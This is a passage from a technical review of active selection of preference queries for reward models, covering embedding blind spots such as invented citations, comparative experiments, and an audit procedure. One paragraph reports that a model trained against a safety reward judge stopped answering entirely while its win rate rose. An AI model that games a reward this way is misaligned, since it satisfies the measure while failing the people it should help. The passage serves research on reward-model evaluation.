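Random selection is the natural control for any rule that relies on an embedding, because it uses no embedding that could make it under-sample a behaviour. On average, it labels each behaviour in proportion to its frequency in the pool. If invented citations decide 0.5% of comparisons, 10,000 random labels will include about 50 of those comparisons, usually between 36 and 64.

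Researchers usually report the benefit of active selection as a reduction in the number of labels needed to reach the same average performance. But fewer labels overall can mean fewer labels on rare behaviours. Suppose 10,000 randomly selected labels include 50 on invented citations, and an active selection rule reaches the same average performance with only 6,700 labels. If the rule selects invented citations at the same rate as random selection, it collects about 34 labels on them. To collect 50, it would have to select them about 1.5 times as often.

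### Experiments that favour active selection

Shen and colleagues tested eight methods, including random selection, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 40,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts. They used embeddings from three language models and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. For every test prompt, they compared the new reward model's ranking of 500 responses with the ranking from a "golden" reward model, an existing model whose scores they treated as correct. They also recorded the golden score of the new model's top choice.

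The two versions of D-optimal selection did best on both measures at every batch size, and their results varied less between runs. They did better with smaller batches, which let the rule use an updated reward model more often. Shen and colleagues present these results only as graphs, so the saving is hard to quantify.

D-optimal selection measured differences in a hidden layer with 64 numbers per response, so a distinction in the original embedding could affect the score only if that layer preserved it. Doubling the layer to 128 numbers made little difference to performance, so 64 seem to have been enough for average results, though not necessarily for rare behaviours.

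When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, nearly every method improved, and entropy sampling improved most. Entropy sampling may have gained most because it wastes labels on pairs with almost identical vectors, and such pairs should be less common when the two answers respond to different prompts. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Melo and colleagues used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They tested on 50,719 such comparisons and on 2,284 comparisons of news article summaries, a kind of text that was not in the pool. Their selection rule, BAL-PM, matched random selection with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit test and 68% fewer on the news test. BALD did no better than random selection on the Reddit test. It beat random selection on the news test, but BAL-PM overtook it as the number of labels grew.

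The 68% figure is less certain than the 33% figure because the news test set is small and the reported standard errors cover only variation between five seeds, not variation from the choice of test summaries. Every method also used 33,083 additional labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training. The comparison is fair because all the methods had these labels, but a developer who is short of labels would not have them.

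Avoiding repeated prompts explains part of BAL-PM's advantage. If the pool's roughly 14,000 prompts each had the same number of comparisons, 10,000 random labels would cover about 7,400 prompts. BAL-PM's batches contained no repeated prompts for most of the training. Melo and colleagues found that the disagreement score also contributed. Neither result shows whether labellers saw more or fewer summaries with a particular fault, such as an invented detail.

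*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also used human labels from Anthropic's data. Its reward model was a weighted sum of the numbers in a frozen Gemma 2 embedding. For each pair, the paper's greedy rule subtracts the size of the predicted reward difference from its margin of error, then selects the pairs with the largest results. A pair with a predicted difference of 3 ± 2 scores −1, so it has lower priority than a pair with a difference of 0.3 ± 0.5, which scores 0.2.

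Over 50 runs with batches of 50, this rule gave more accurate reward models than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest predicted difference, started slowly and caught up. The paper attributes the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the labels it collects. This explanation is doubtful because the paper's formula for D-optimal design uses predictions based on those labels.

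In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two existing reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. The paper reports the improvement as a percentage of the alternative's gain over picking a response at random, so a large percentage can reflect a small difference in quality. For example, if a random response scores 0 on average, the alternative's choices score 0.10 and the greedy rule's choices score 0.12, the improvement is 20%.

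The paper also gives a theoretical argument for adapting to the difficulty of each pair. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each of which depends on its own feature. The true reward difference is a small number $\varepsilon$ for one pair and 1 for the rest. A rule that spreads its labels evenly needs roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to rank every pair correctly, because the easy pairs keep receiving labels until the hard one is settled. The greedy rule needs roughly $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the even rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The even rule in the paper's proof comes from optimal design, but random selection spreads its labels just as evenly.

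The theory assumes that each pair's reward difference is nonzero and is a weighted sum of the features, so the guarantee excludes exactly the pairs that the embedding cannot separate.

An experiment with artificial data comes closer to the problem of near collisions. It used 100 pairs described by 15 features. For 60 of them, the difference vectors had length 1 and pointed in varied directions. The other 40 had much smaller reward differences, and their difference vectors were only 0.15 long and otherwise varied along a single shared direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the 40 short vectors and made few queries in the other directions. After 20,000 labels, it had confidently determined the preferred response for far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection.

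Here the rule mostly selected pairs that the embedding barely separated, and few that were easy to tell apart. This is the reverse of the simple explanation for blind spots, in which a rule misses the barely separated pairs.

### One pair from thirty responses

Melikidze and colleagues got mixed results. For each prompt, they chose one pair of responses from 30, had a language model label it, and trained a new reward model on the text. The model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 before this training, and the table gives the increase for four collections of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences under 0.02 as too small to count. For the UltraFeedback prompts, the last column gives the average gap between the labeller's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

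| Rule | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Both combined | Tulu 3 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.223 | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.96 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.262 | 0.292 | 0.383 | 2.59 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.309 | 0.348 | 2.78 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.51 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.230 | 0.184 | 0.219 | 0.264 | 0.18 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.27 |
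| Fixed pair of models | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 1.63 |

Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response from between its confidence bounds, picks the response with the highest draw, and repeats the process to pick the second response. Like MaxMinLCB, it tends to compare two strong responses. The last rule always compares a response from the smallest Qwen3 model with one from a much larger Qwen3 model, on the assumption that the larger model's response is better.

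DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four collections, though only by 0.023 on the last two. MaxMinLCB did worse than random selection on all four. Both rules used the same frozen embedding and the same kind of ensemble, so the choice of rule alone can determine whether active selection does better or worse than random selection.

DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection is less certain than the table suggests. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with five random seeds, its average gain was 0.282, with a standard deviation of 0.011. That is almost the same as the 0.278 for random selection and well below the 0.339 in the table, a gap they do not explain.

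Tuning may explain some of the difference. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark they used to report results. Random selection had no settings to tune. With DeltaUCB's standard deviation, the best of 12 runs would score about 0.018 above the average even if all 12 settings were equally good, which would account for a third of DeltaUCB's gap. DRTS's scores varied more, so the same calculation gives 0.041, enough to account for its whole drop from 0.312 to 0.277.

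The largest reductions in data also came from training language models directly on the preference pairs, not from training reward models. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DeltaUCB or DRTS did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs, while reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit more from variety than from large differences in quality. Consistent with this, the fixed pair of models produced the best directly trained language models on the UltraFeedback prompts but by far the worst reward models.

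Melikidze and colleagues counted how often each selection rule chose each of the 30 language models. Random selection chose them about equally. InfoMax favoured small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict, while MaxMinLCB and double Thompson sampling favoured large, recent ones. If small models invent more citations, InfoMax would probably have sent more invented citations to the labeller. The counts cannot confirm this because they do not describe what the responses contain.

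The score gaps suggest another way DeltaUCB could miss a behaviour. Its pairs differed by 2.59 points on average, so most of them compared a good answer with a poor one. The two magnesium answers differ only in whether the cited trial exists. DeltaUCB would rarely have compared two answers like these unless the ensemble had already learned to score invented citations lower.

### Random selection when the model writes new responses

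The most negative results come from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which uses online direct preference optimisation. The language model writes new responses throughout training, a judge labels pairs of them, and the model trains on the labels. The active rule first picks the prompts for which the model is most uncertain what to write, then, among those, the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

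The experiment tests whether a common kind of active selection reliably beats random choice. It cannot show whether embedding-based selection neglects particular behaviours, because this rule does not measure distance in an embedding and there is no separate reward model. Oh and colleagues list diversity-based rules among the methods they did not test.

Oh and colleagues compared embedding-based selection with random selection across four language models, three sets of prompts and several judges, with three seeds for each combination. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of 27 combinations, including all six with judges from the GPT-5 family. They suggest that pretrained models need little steering, and that the models' fresh responses are varied and relevant enough for random pairs to be useful.

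Active selection also took 181 seconds of computing per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This extra time matters when a model provides cheap labels, but much less when people have to read every pair.

Active selection did sometimes prevent a large drop in general ability. Oh and colleagues tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness, random selection lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point with either judge. For Llama-3.2-3B with one of these judges, accuracy fell by 11.5 points under random selection and 0.9 under active selection.

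The opposite also happened on general instructions with the same judge, where Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six cases with random selection and three with active selection. In most of these cases the standard deviation is larger than the fall, as it would be if one seed in three had collapsed. A difference of six to three could easily be chance, so the evidence that active selection protects against collapse is weak.

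### What the measures could detect

None of these experiments reports how many labels a particular behaviour received or how often the final model misjudged it. No published study appears to report either figure for reward models trained with different selection embeddings. The closest evidence is from text classification, where Silcock and Löwe measured how much hate speech against each religious group their learner found.

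In several of the experiments, a blind spot in the labeller could also hide the problem.

| Experiment | Who labelled the queries | How the researchers measured the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A golden reward model | Agreement with golden scores |
| Melo and colleagues | People | Predictions of people's choices |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | People | Predictions of people's choices, and scores from two reward models |
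| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | RewardBench 2 |
| Oh and colleagues | A reward model or GPT-5 | Win rate according to a judge, and seven benchmarks |

If the golden reward model doesn't penalize invented citations, the new reward model learns the same error from its labels. Evaluation against the golden model then counts that error as correct, so a selection rule would score no better for finding many invented citations. Human labels avoid this problem only if the labellers checked the sources.

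In an experiment by Oh and colleagues, a model's win rate rose even as it stopped answering. They trained Gemma-2B with Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, as the judge. The average length of 16 sampled responses fell from 206 characters at the start to zero by step 500, while the win rate under that judge rose from 50% to over 70%. The separate benchmarks can reveal a failure this severe, but would not reveal a growing habit of inventing sources.

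The language model that labelled pairs for Melikidze and colleagues scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, but it gave no written reasoning and could not look up sources. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, it chose the right answer out of four 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even if a rule selected the most useful pairs for this skill, many of their labels would probably be wrong.

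Average measures would also hide a rare error that the judge does recognise. If 0.5% of responses contained an invented citation, two or three of the 500 responses to each prompt in Shen and colleagues' ranking test would have one. Moving one response from the middle of the ranking to the top lowers the rank correlation by only 0.003, so three such errors would lower it by less than 0.01. At the same rate, 96% of prompts in the best-of-eight test would have no such response for the reward model to choose.

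Scores for separate categories would help, but Melikidze and colleagues report them only for reward models trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset, not for each selection rule. Category scores are also noisy. Across random seeds, the standard deviation was about 0.03 for mathematics and for precise instructions, compared with 0.011 for the average score. With one run per rule, two rules would have to differ by about 0.085 in either category for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

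Counting how many of the selected pairs contain a given behaviour would be a more sensitive test of selection, and it needs no new training. Melikidze and colleagues have published the datasets their selection rules produced, with about 60,000 pairs per rule from the UltraFeedback prompts. If 0.5% of the responses in the pool contained an invented citation, random selection would have picked about 600 pairs with at least one. A rule that picked 20% fewer would have about 480, a difference more than three times as large as chance would normally produce. Someone would have to look up the citations in the selected answers, but could then tell whether each rule had picked too few pairs with invented ones.

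## How to audit for these blind spots and correct them

A team that selects preference queries with an embedding can audit its system in five steps: test the embedding on behaviours the team can name, search for others, count the labels each behaviour will get, keep a reserve of randomly chosen labels, and run an experiment to trace the cause of an error. The first three steps need no preference labels, because the team can see which queries the selection rule picks before paying anyone to label them.

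### Minimal pairs for named behaviours

The team lists behaviours that the reward model must rank correctly, such as invented citations or wrong doses, and runs the minimal-pair test on the selection embedding for each one. The distances between paired responses show how a coverage rule would treat the behaviour, and the probe shows how much a simple reward model could learn about it.

The pairs need checking first, because a language model asked for a bad answer may write a good one. Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, tested whether embeddings distinguish working code from almost identical broken code. They paired 939 correct Python functions with 3,755 broken versions, each with a single edit that made it fail at least one test. In their early attempts, 127 of 400 supposedly broken versions passed every test. After they switched to another language model and told it to make one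 small edit instead of rewriting the algorithm, only 3 of 4,112 passed.

The same mistake would distort a test of citations. If 32% of the "invented" papers existed, a probe that perfectly separated real from invented papers would score only about 84%, because it would do no better than chance on pairs where both papers were real. Someone therefore has to look up every reference.

Kapoor and Khan ranked all the functions by their similarity to a written description of each task. The best of 23 embedding setups always had a correct function in its top ten, but ranked one first for only 33.1% of the descriptions. Guessing at random among the five versions of the right function would succeed 20% of the time. For the four leading setups, 91.5 to 99.4% of the wrong first choices were broken versions of the right function. Without the broken versions, the embeddings would have looked almost perfect.

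A team should test the embedding on answers of the same length as those it will select from. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* plots the similarity between original and edited texts, with one curve for edits that change the meaning and one for harmless edits, and measures how far the curves overlap, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). For English web text, the overlap with the embedding model LaBSE was 0.36 on short sentences and 0.56 on sentences of all lengths. A team should also look at the curves, because the overlap doesn't show which kind of edit moved the vector further. With FastText, an older model, harmless edits moved the vector more than negation did.

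A backbone that fails the distance test may still contain the information. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space, on matching two images to captions that differed only in "left" and "right". CLIP matched both correctly in 1.9% of cases, well below the 25% expected from guessing. LLaVA-1.5, which feeds the output of the same frozen image encoder into a language model, scored 93.2%. Much of the detail was in the vectors for separate patches of the image, and a version of LLaVA trained on the single summary vector did worse than guessing. A team working with text could similarly probe the token vectors before rejecting a backbone.

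Token vectors helped less in a test on text. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) used pairs of sentences that share most of their words, only some of which mean the same thing. Nineteen embedding models separated the two kinds of pairs with an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Matching the sentences token by token, with vectors from ordinary language models, gave 0.62 to 0.71. A small network that read both sets of token vectors reached 0.68 to 0.87, but needed 49,000 labelled pairs. When a language model read both sentences together, a linear probe on its internal vector scored 0.90 to 0.96 after training on about 1,200 pairs. Some of the information that seems to be missing may therefore be easy to recover, but only with a model that reads both texts at once.

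Minimal pairs can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to write pairs for.

### Searching for unnamed behaviours

If two texts are close together in one embedding and far apart in another, the first embedding may be missing a difference between them. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) developed a search for such pairs to test systems that handle images, and applied it to CLIP's text encoder. From a large collection of sentences, they kept the pairs whose similarity in a second model, DistilRoBERTa, was below 0.7, and took the 150 of these with the highest CLIP similarity. They then asked language models what kinds of mistake the pairs had in common.

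The search produced 14 kinds of failure, including negation and the difference between "a few" and "many". Language models that weren't shown the pairs named only 2 of the 14. The kinds of failure found also depended on the collection searched. Differences in time turned up only in a set of image captions, and differences in number only in a set of sentences written for testing logical inference.

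*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used the same method on images, looking for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. People inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions covering 150 of the pairs, such as which way a dog is facing. Human participants answered 95.7% correctly. Most of the AI systems tested, all leading ones at the time, got both questions about a pair right less often than random guessing would.

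For preference queries, the search could work like this:

1. Embed every response with the selection embedding and with a second model trained on different data or for a different purpose.
2. For each prompt, find the pairs of responses that are closest in the selection embedding.
3. Keep the pairs that are far apart in the second embedding.
4. Ask a language model to describe the differences, and have people decide which ones matter.
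5. Write minimal pairs for each difference that matters.

Comparing only responses to the same prompt removes most differences in topic and makes the search feasible. With 60,000 prompts and 30 responses to each, there are about 26 million such pairs, compared with 1.6 trillion pairs across all responses. Ranks are safer than fixed thresholds in steps 2 and 3 because typical similarities differ between embeddings.

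A newer method compares whole groups of texts. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, make a table of the similarities between all $n$ texts in each embedding, and subtract one table from the other:

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\,(K_1 - K_2)$$

The eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ with the largest eigenvalues point to groups that the first embedding keeps together more strongly than the second does. Take four answers, two with real citations and two with invented ones. If the selection embedding gives every pair a similarity of 1, while a second embedding gives 1 within each kind and 0 between them, then subtracting the first table from the second gives

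$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is 0.5, and its eigenvector is proportional to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The signs separate the real citations from the invented ones, even though nothing in the method specifies that citations matter.

Jalali and colleagues' method is practical for large pools because the table it uses doesn't grow with the number of texts. For two embeddings with 1,000 numbers each, the table can be 2,000 by 2,000. On 10,000 sentences written by GPT-4o, they found that CLIP grouped sentences by the objects they mention, while RoBERTa grouped them by profession and gender.

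Rare behaviours are hard to find this way because the eigenvalue is smaller when a group is rare. In the idealised case above, it equals the square root of the product of the two groups' shares. If the merged groups are answers with real citations (9.5% of the pool) and answers with invented ones (0.5%), the eigenvalue is about 0.02. Two topics with 20% of the pool each would give 0.2, so the citation difference could be far down the list.

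Any search of this kind also fails when both embeddings miss the same difference. Deng's results suggest that this is common, since none of the 19 embedding models did well. A team can replace the second embedding with a model that reads both answers together, and use the selection embedding only to pick which pairs to check. The choice of model matters, because among those built to score pairs of texts for search engines, one scored 0.94 on Deng's test and others only 0.55 to 0.64. Even a good model would need to look up references to detect that a cited paper doesn't exist.

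### Counting labels

The team can then compare each behaviour's share of the selected queries with its share of the pool to see whether the rule neglects it. Neglect is harder to detect when the behaviour is rare. If 0.5% of the pool's queries contain an invented citation, 3,200 queries chosen at random for labelling would include about 16 of them, with a standard deviation of 4. A rule that selected them half as often would get about 8, which is two standard deviations lower and only just distinguishable from chance.

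An automatic detector reduces the number of queries people must read, but its false positives can hide under-selection. Suppose 0.5% of the queries in the pool contain an invented citation, and the detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. It then flags 1.45% of the pool, and fewer than a third of the flagged queries contain an invented citation. If the selection rule picks such queries at half their natural rate, the flagged share falls only to 1.22%, so the ratio of selected share to pool share appears to be 0.85 instead of 0.5. People therefore need to check the flagged queries in both the pool and the selected set.

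It also helps to count separately the queries whose responses differ mainly in the behaviour, because the labels on other queries may depend on something else.

Counting doesn't show whether the labellers were right, and it can't detect behaviours that are missing from the pool.

### A random reserve

A reserve of randomly chosen queries, labelled and kept out of training, gives every behaviour in the pool a chance to appear in the test data. If a behaviour has a share $q$ of the queries, the number of draws needed to see it at least once with 95% probability is

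$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - q)}$$

If a behaviour appears in 0.5% of queries, it takes 598 random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. But one example rarely reveals a pattern. A reward model that is right 75% of the time makes about 150 errors on 598 queries, and a reader would have no reason to single out the one with an invented citation. A 95% chance of seeing at least five examples takes about 1,830 draws.

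Measuring accuracy takes far more. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a team needs about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

examples of the behaviour. At 0.5% of queries, that means about 19,200 random draws. Writing 96 minimal pairs is much cheaper, so the team should use the reserve to notice problems and written tests to measure them.

The reserve needs fresh queries once the language model trains against the reward model, because training makes overrated behaviours more common and underrated ones rarer. If 22% of responses contain an invented citation, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 13 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

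### Tracing the cause by experiment

When the reward model fails on a set of minimal pairs, the team can test whether the selection embedding is responsible. It selects three equal-sized sets of queries from the same pool: one with the current embedding A, one with the same selection rule but an embedding B that separates the behaviour better, and one at random. The team then trains two reward models on each set, one with the frozen backbone it plans to use and one that also updates the language model's weights, and scores all six on the minimal pairs.

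These invented accuracies show the patterns to look for:

| Queries selected with | Reward model | Selection-caused | Representation-caused | Both causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding A | Frozen | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Embedding A | Fine-tuned | 55% | 84% | 54% |
| Embedding B | Frozen | 76% | 50% | 51% |
| Embedding B | Fine-tuned | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Random | Frozen | 75% | 51% | 50% |
| Random | Fine-tuned | 83% | 83% | 84% |

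If query selection causes the blind spot, both reward models fail when trained on embedding A's queries and improve when trained on either of the other two sets. If the representation causes it, the frozen model fails with all three sets, while the fine-tuned model succeeds with all three. If both are causes, only the fine-tuned model succeeds, and only when trained on queries that embedding A did not choose. This last pattern is likely when A does not distinguish the two behaviours and is also the frozen model's input.

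If all six models score near 50%, the labels may include too few examples of the behaviour. A behaviour with a frequency of 0.5% appears only about 25 times in a random set of 5,000 labels. The team can make it more common by replacing some answers in the pool with edited copies, much as Kapoor and Khan put broken functions into their search collection. Replacing answers instead of adding them keeps each cluster about the same size, which matters because many rules respond to density. If the scores are still near 50% or fall below it, the labellers may be choosing the wrong answers, and people who have checked the facts should relabel a sample.

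All six models should be tested on the same minimal pairs, because paired comparisons are more sensitive. Suppose one model is right on 120 of 200 pairs and a second is right on 140. If the results are treated as separate samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But if the second model alone was right on 30 pairs and the first alone on 10, McNemar's test, which Kapoor and Khan also use, uses only those 40 pairs and gives a probability of about 0.2%.

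The experiment needs 15,000 labels for three sets of 5,000, because the frozen and fine-tuned models use the same labels. Training each type of model five times on each set would include 15 fine-tuning runs. Sun, Shen and colleagues reported 4,755 seconds for one run, so 15 would take about 20 hours on one graphics processor. Repeating the training shows how much the results vary between runs, but not how much they would change with a different selection of queries.

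### Getting the missing queries labelled

When selection causes the blind spot, the simplest correction is to choose a fixed share of the queries at random. This makes labelling only slightly less efficient. BAL-PM needed about a third fewer labels than random selection, so each of its labels was worth roughly 1.5 random ones. If a tenth of the labels are random, the average falls to 1.45, a loss of about 3%. But for a behaviour that appears in 0.5% of queries, the random share adds only about five relevant labels in every 10,000, probably too few to teach the reward model much.

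Selecting queries with several embeddings helps if at least one of them separates answers that show the behaviour from answers that don't. Suppose two answers are 5% of the typical distance apart in one embedding and 80% in another. After scaling both embeddings to the same typical distance and joining their vectors, the answers are 57% of the typical distance apart, so a distance rule would treat them as different. The drawback is that the same number of labels has to cover more directions in the combined space.

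Combining embeddings inside a model can cause other problems. *Eyes Wide Shut?* blended DINOv2's features with CLIP's in a system that answers questions about images. The system distinguished visual details better but followed instructions less well, especially when DINOv2 supplied at least 87.5% of the blend. Supplying both sets of features side by side, instead of averaging them, avoided this decline. A team that uses the combined features only to select queries should not have this problem, which arises only if the reward model takes them as input.

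Importance weighting leaves the selection as it is and changes how much each label counts. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' method, the selection rule assigns each example a probability $p$ of being labelled, and each labelled example gets a weight of $1/p$ in training. An example with a 1% chance of being labelled gets a weight of 100 when it is labelled, so on average it counts as much as if it were always labelled.

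Any one sample can differ a lot from that average. Suppose the pool has 100 queries with invented citations, each with a 1% chance of selection. There is a 37% chance that none of them gets a label. If only one does, it is weighted as 100 queries, so a single labelling mistake could train the reward model toward the wrong preference. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the weighted training error is reliable when every selection probability $p$ is at least some minimum $p_{\min}$ above zero. This requires at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary learning, a worst-case bound of 200 times as many when the minimum is 0.1.

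Weighting can't correct for queries that had no chance of selection, because they have no labels to weight. Rules that always take the highest-scoring queries, such as k-centre and D-optimal selection, exclude most of the pool in this way. Beygelzimer and colleagues also describe a method that needs no fixed minimum for the selection probability $p$ and instead sets it by how much the remaining candidate models differ on an example. If the candidates all use one frozen embedding, they agree exactly on two responses with identical vectors, so $p$ is zero for that pair. The proof still holds, because it only guarantees doing nearly as well as the best candidate, which has the same blind spot. The guarantee doesn't cover a final reward model that takes the text as input.

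People can also look for examples themselves. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, faced this problem when training classifiers to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or other objectionable content. Some kinds of page were as rare as one in 10 million. On six collections of text, they simulated people searching for examples of both classes by training on equal numbers of rare and common ones. This was far more effective than uncertainty sampling. When they made the rare class 10,000 times less common than the other, neither random selection nor uncertainty sampling reliably found even one rare example in 10,000 tries.

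On a collection of newsgroup posts, search matched uncertainty sampling even when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. Starting with search and then switching to uncertainty sampling did better than either method alone. In the company's own work, finding several hundred rare pages cost only about twice as much per page as labelling. If finding an example costs eight times as much as a label, 50 examples of invented citations would cost as much as 400 labels, whereas finding 50 by labelling at random would take 10,000 labels.

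Attenberg and Provost simulated search by drawing random examples from the rare class, which may have made search look more reliable than it is. Real people find the cases they think of first or the ones their search engine ranks highest. They also warn that keyword filters make the test data as one-sided as the training data. For example, a team that collects invented citations in medical answers should also test the reward model on invented citations in legal and historical answers that somebody else gathered.

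With preference data, a team can search for the missing responses and also write them, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their rewritten pairs.

*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) automates part of the search. In each round it picks ten varied labelled examples of each class as anchors, finds the 50 nearest unlabelled neighbours of each anchor, and runs an ordinary selection rule on only those neighbours. The anchors change every round, so the rule is applied to different parts of the unlabelled data.

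Lesci and Vlachos tested AnchorAL with entropy sampling on product descriptions, of which 0.09% belonged to the rare class they wanted to find. They scored each method by adding up its F1 on that class over the whole run. With equal numbers of labels, AnchorAL scored 64.9, while entropy sampling on random parts of the pool scored 54.3. SEALS, an earlier method that searches near every labelled example, scored 63.7. Selection took about 4 minutes in total with AnchorAL and 85 with SEALS, so the clearest gain over SEALS was in speed. On two of the other three datasets, SEALS scored slightly higher for the same number of labels.

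AnchorAL needs labelled examples of a behaviour to start from, so it can't discover a new behaviour. It also finds neighbours through a fixed embedding, in this case MPNet. If that embedding gives real and invented citations the same vectors, the neighbours of an answer with an invented citation are just other answers on the same topic. If 5% of those answers contain invented citations, two or three of 50 neighbours would have one, no more than in a random sample of 50 answers on that topic.

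### Changing the embedding

When the representation causes a blind spot, the reward model needs different features. The direct solution is to fine-tune the whole model on correct labels. A team that wants to keep the embedding frozen during reward training can instead retrain it beforehand to separate the missed behaviour from others, but this may damage other distinctions.

Deng retrained three embedding models on the sentence pairs with shared words, which made them better at that test but worse at judging similarity more generally. Their scores on new pairs of the same kind rose to between 0.87 and 0.93. But all three got worse at recognising duplicates among question pairs from a different source, with one falling from 0.83 to 0.69, and their correlation with human similarity ratings fell from between 0.87 and 0.90 to about 0.61.

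Retraining towards another embedding worked better in one case. Jalali and colleagues kept CLIP's original training objective and added a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ to make CLIP's groups resemble DINOv2's. A simple classifier on CLIP's image features then identified 73.9% of photographs correctly, up from 67.2%, while DINOv2 reached 79.0%. Keeping the original objective may have limited the damage, but an image classification test wouldn't show what CLIP had lost elsewhere. The method also needs a second embedding that already makes the distinction the first one misses.

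Extra training data may not help if the information never reaches the summary vector. Li, Koh and Du trained CLIP further on LLaVA's data, including captions with "left" and "right" swapped, with the image encoder frozen. CLIP still matched both images correctly at most 1.9% of the time.

To correct selection without changing the embedding, a team can add a model that processes two texts together. Deng did this for a system that matches users' questions to a list of stored questions. On the cases where similar wording had misled the embedding, the share of correct first choices rose from 47% to 88%. In k-centre selection, the added model could compare each answer that the embedding treats as already covered with its labelled neighbour. If the two answers differ in a way that matters, the unlabelled one would become eligible for labelling again. With 20,000 answers and one neighbour each,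 this takes at most 20,000 comparisons per round.

Whenever the embedding changes, the team has to repeat the minimal-pair tests for every behaviour on its list, because the new version may fail to separate two behaviours that the old one separated.
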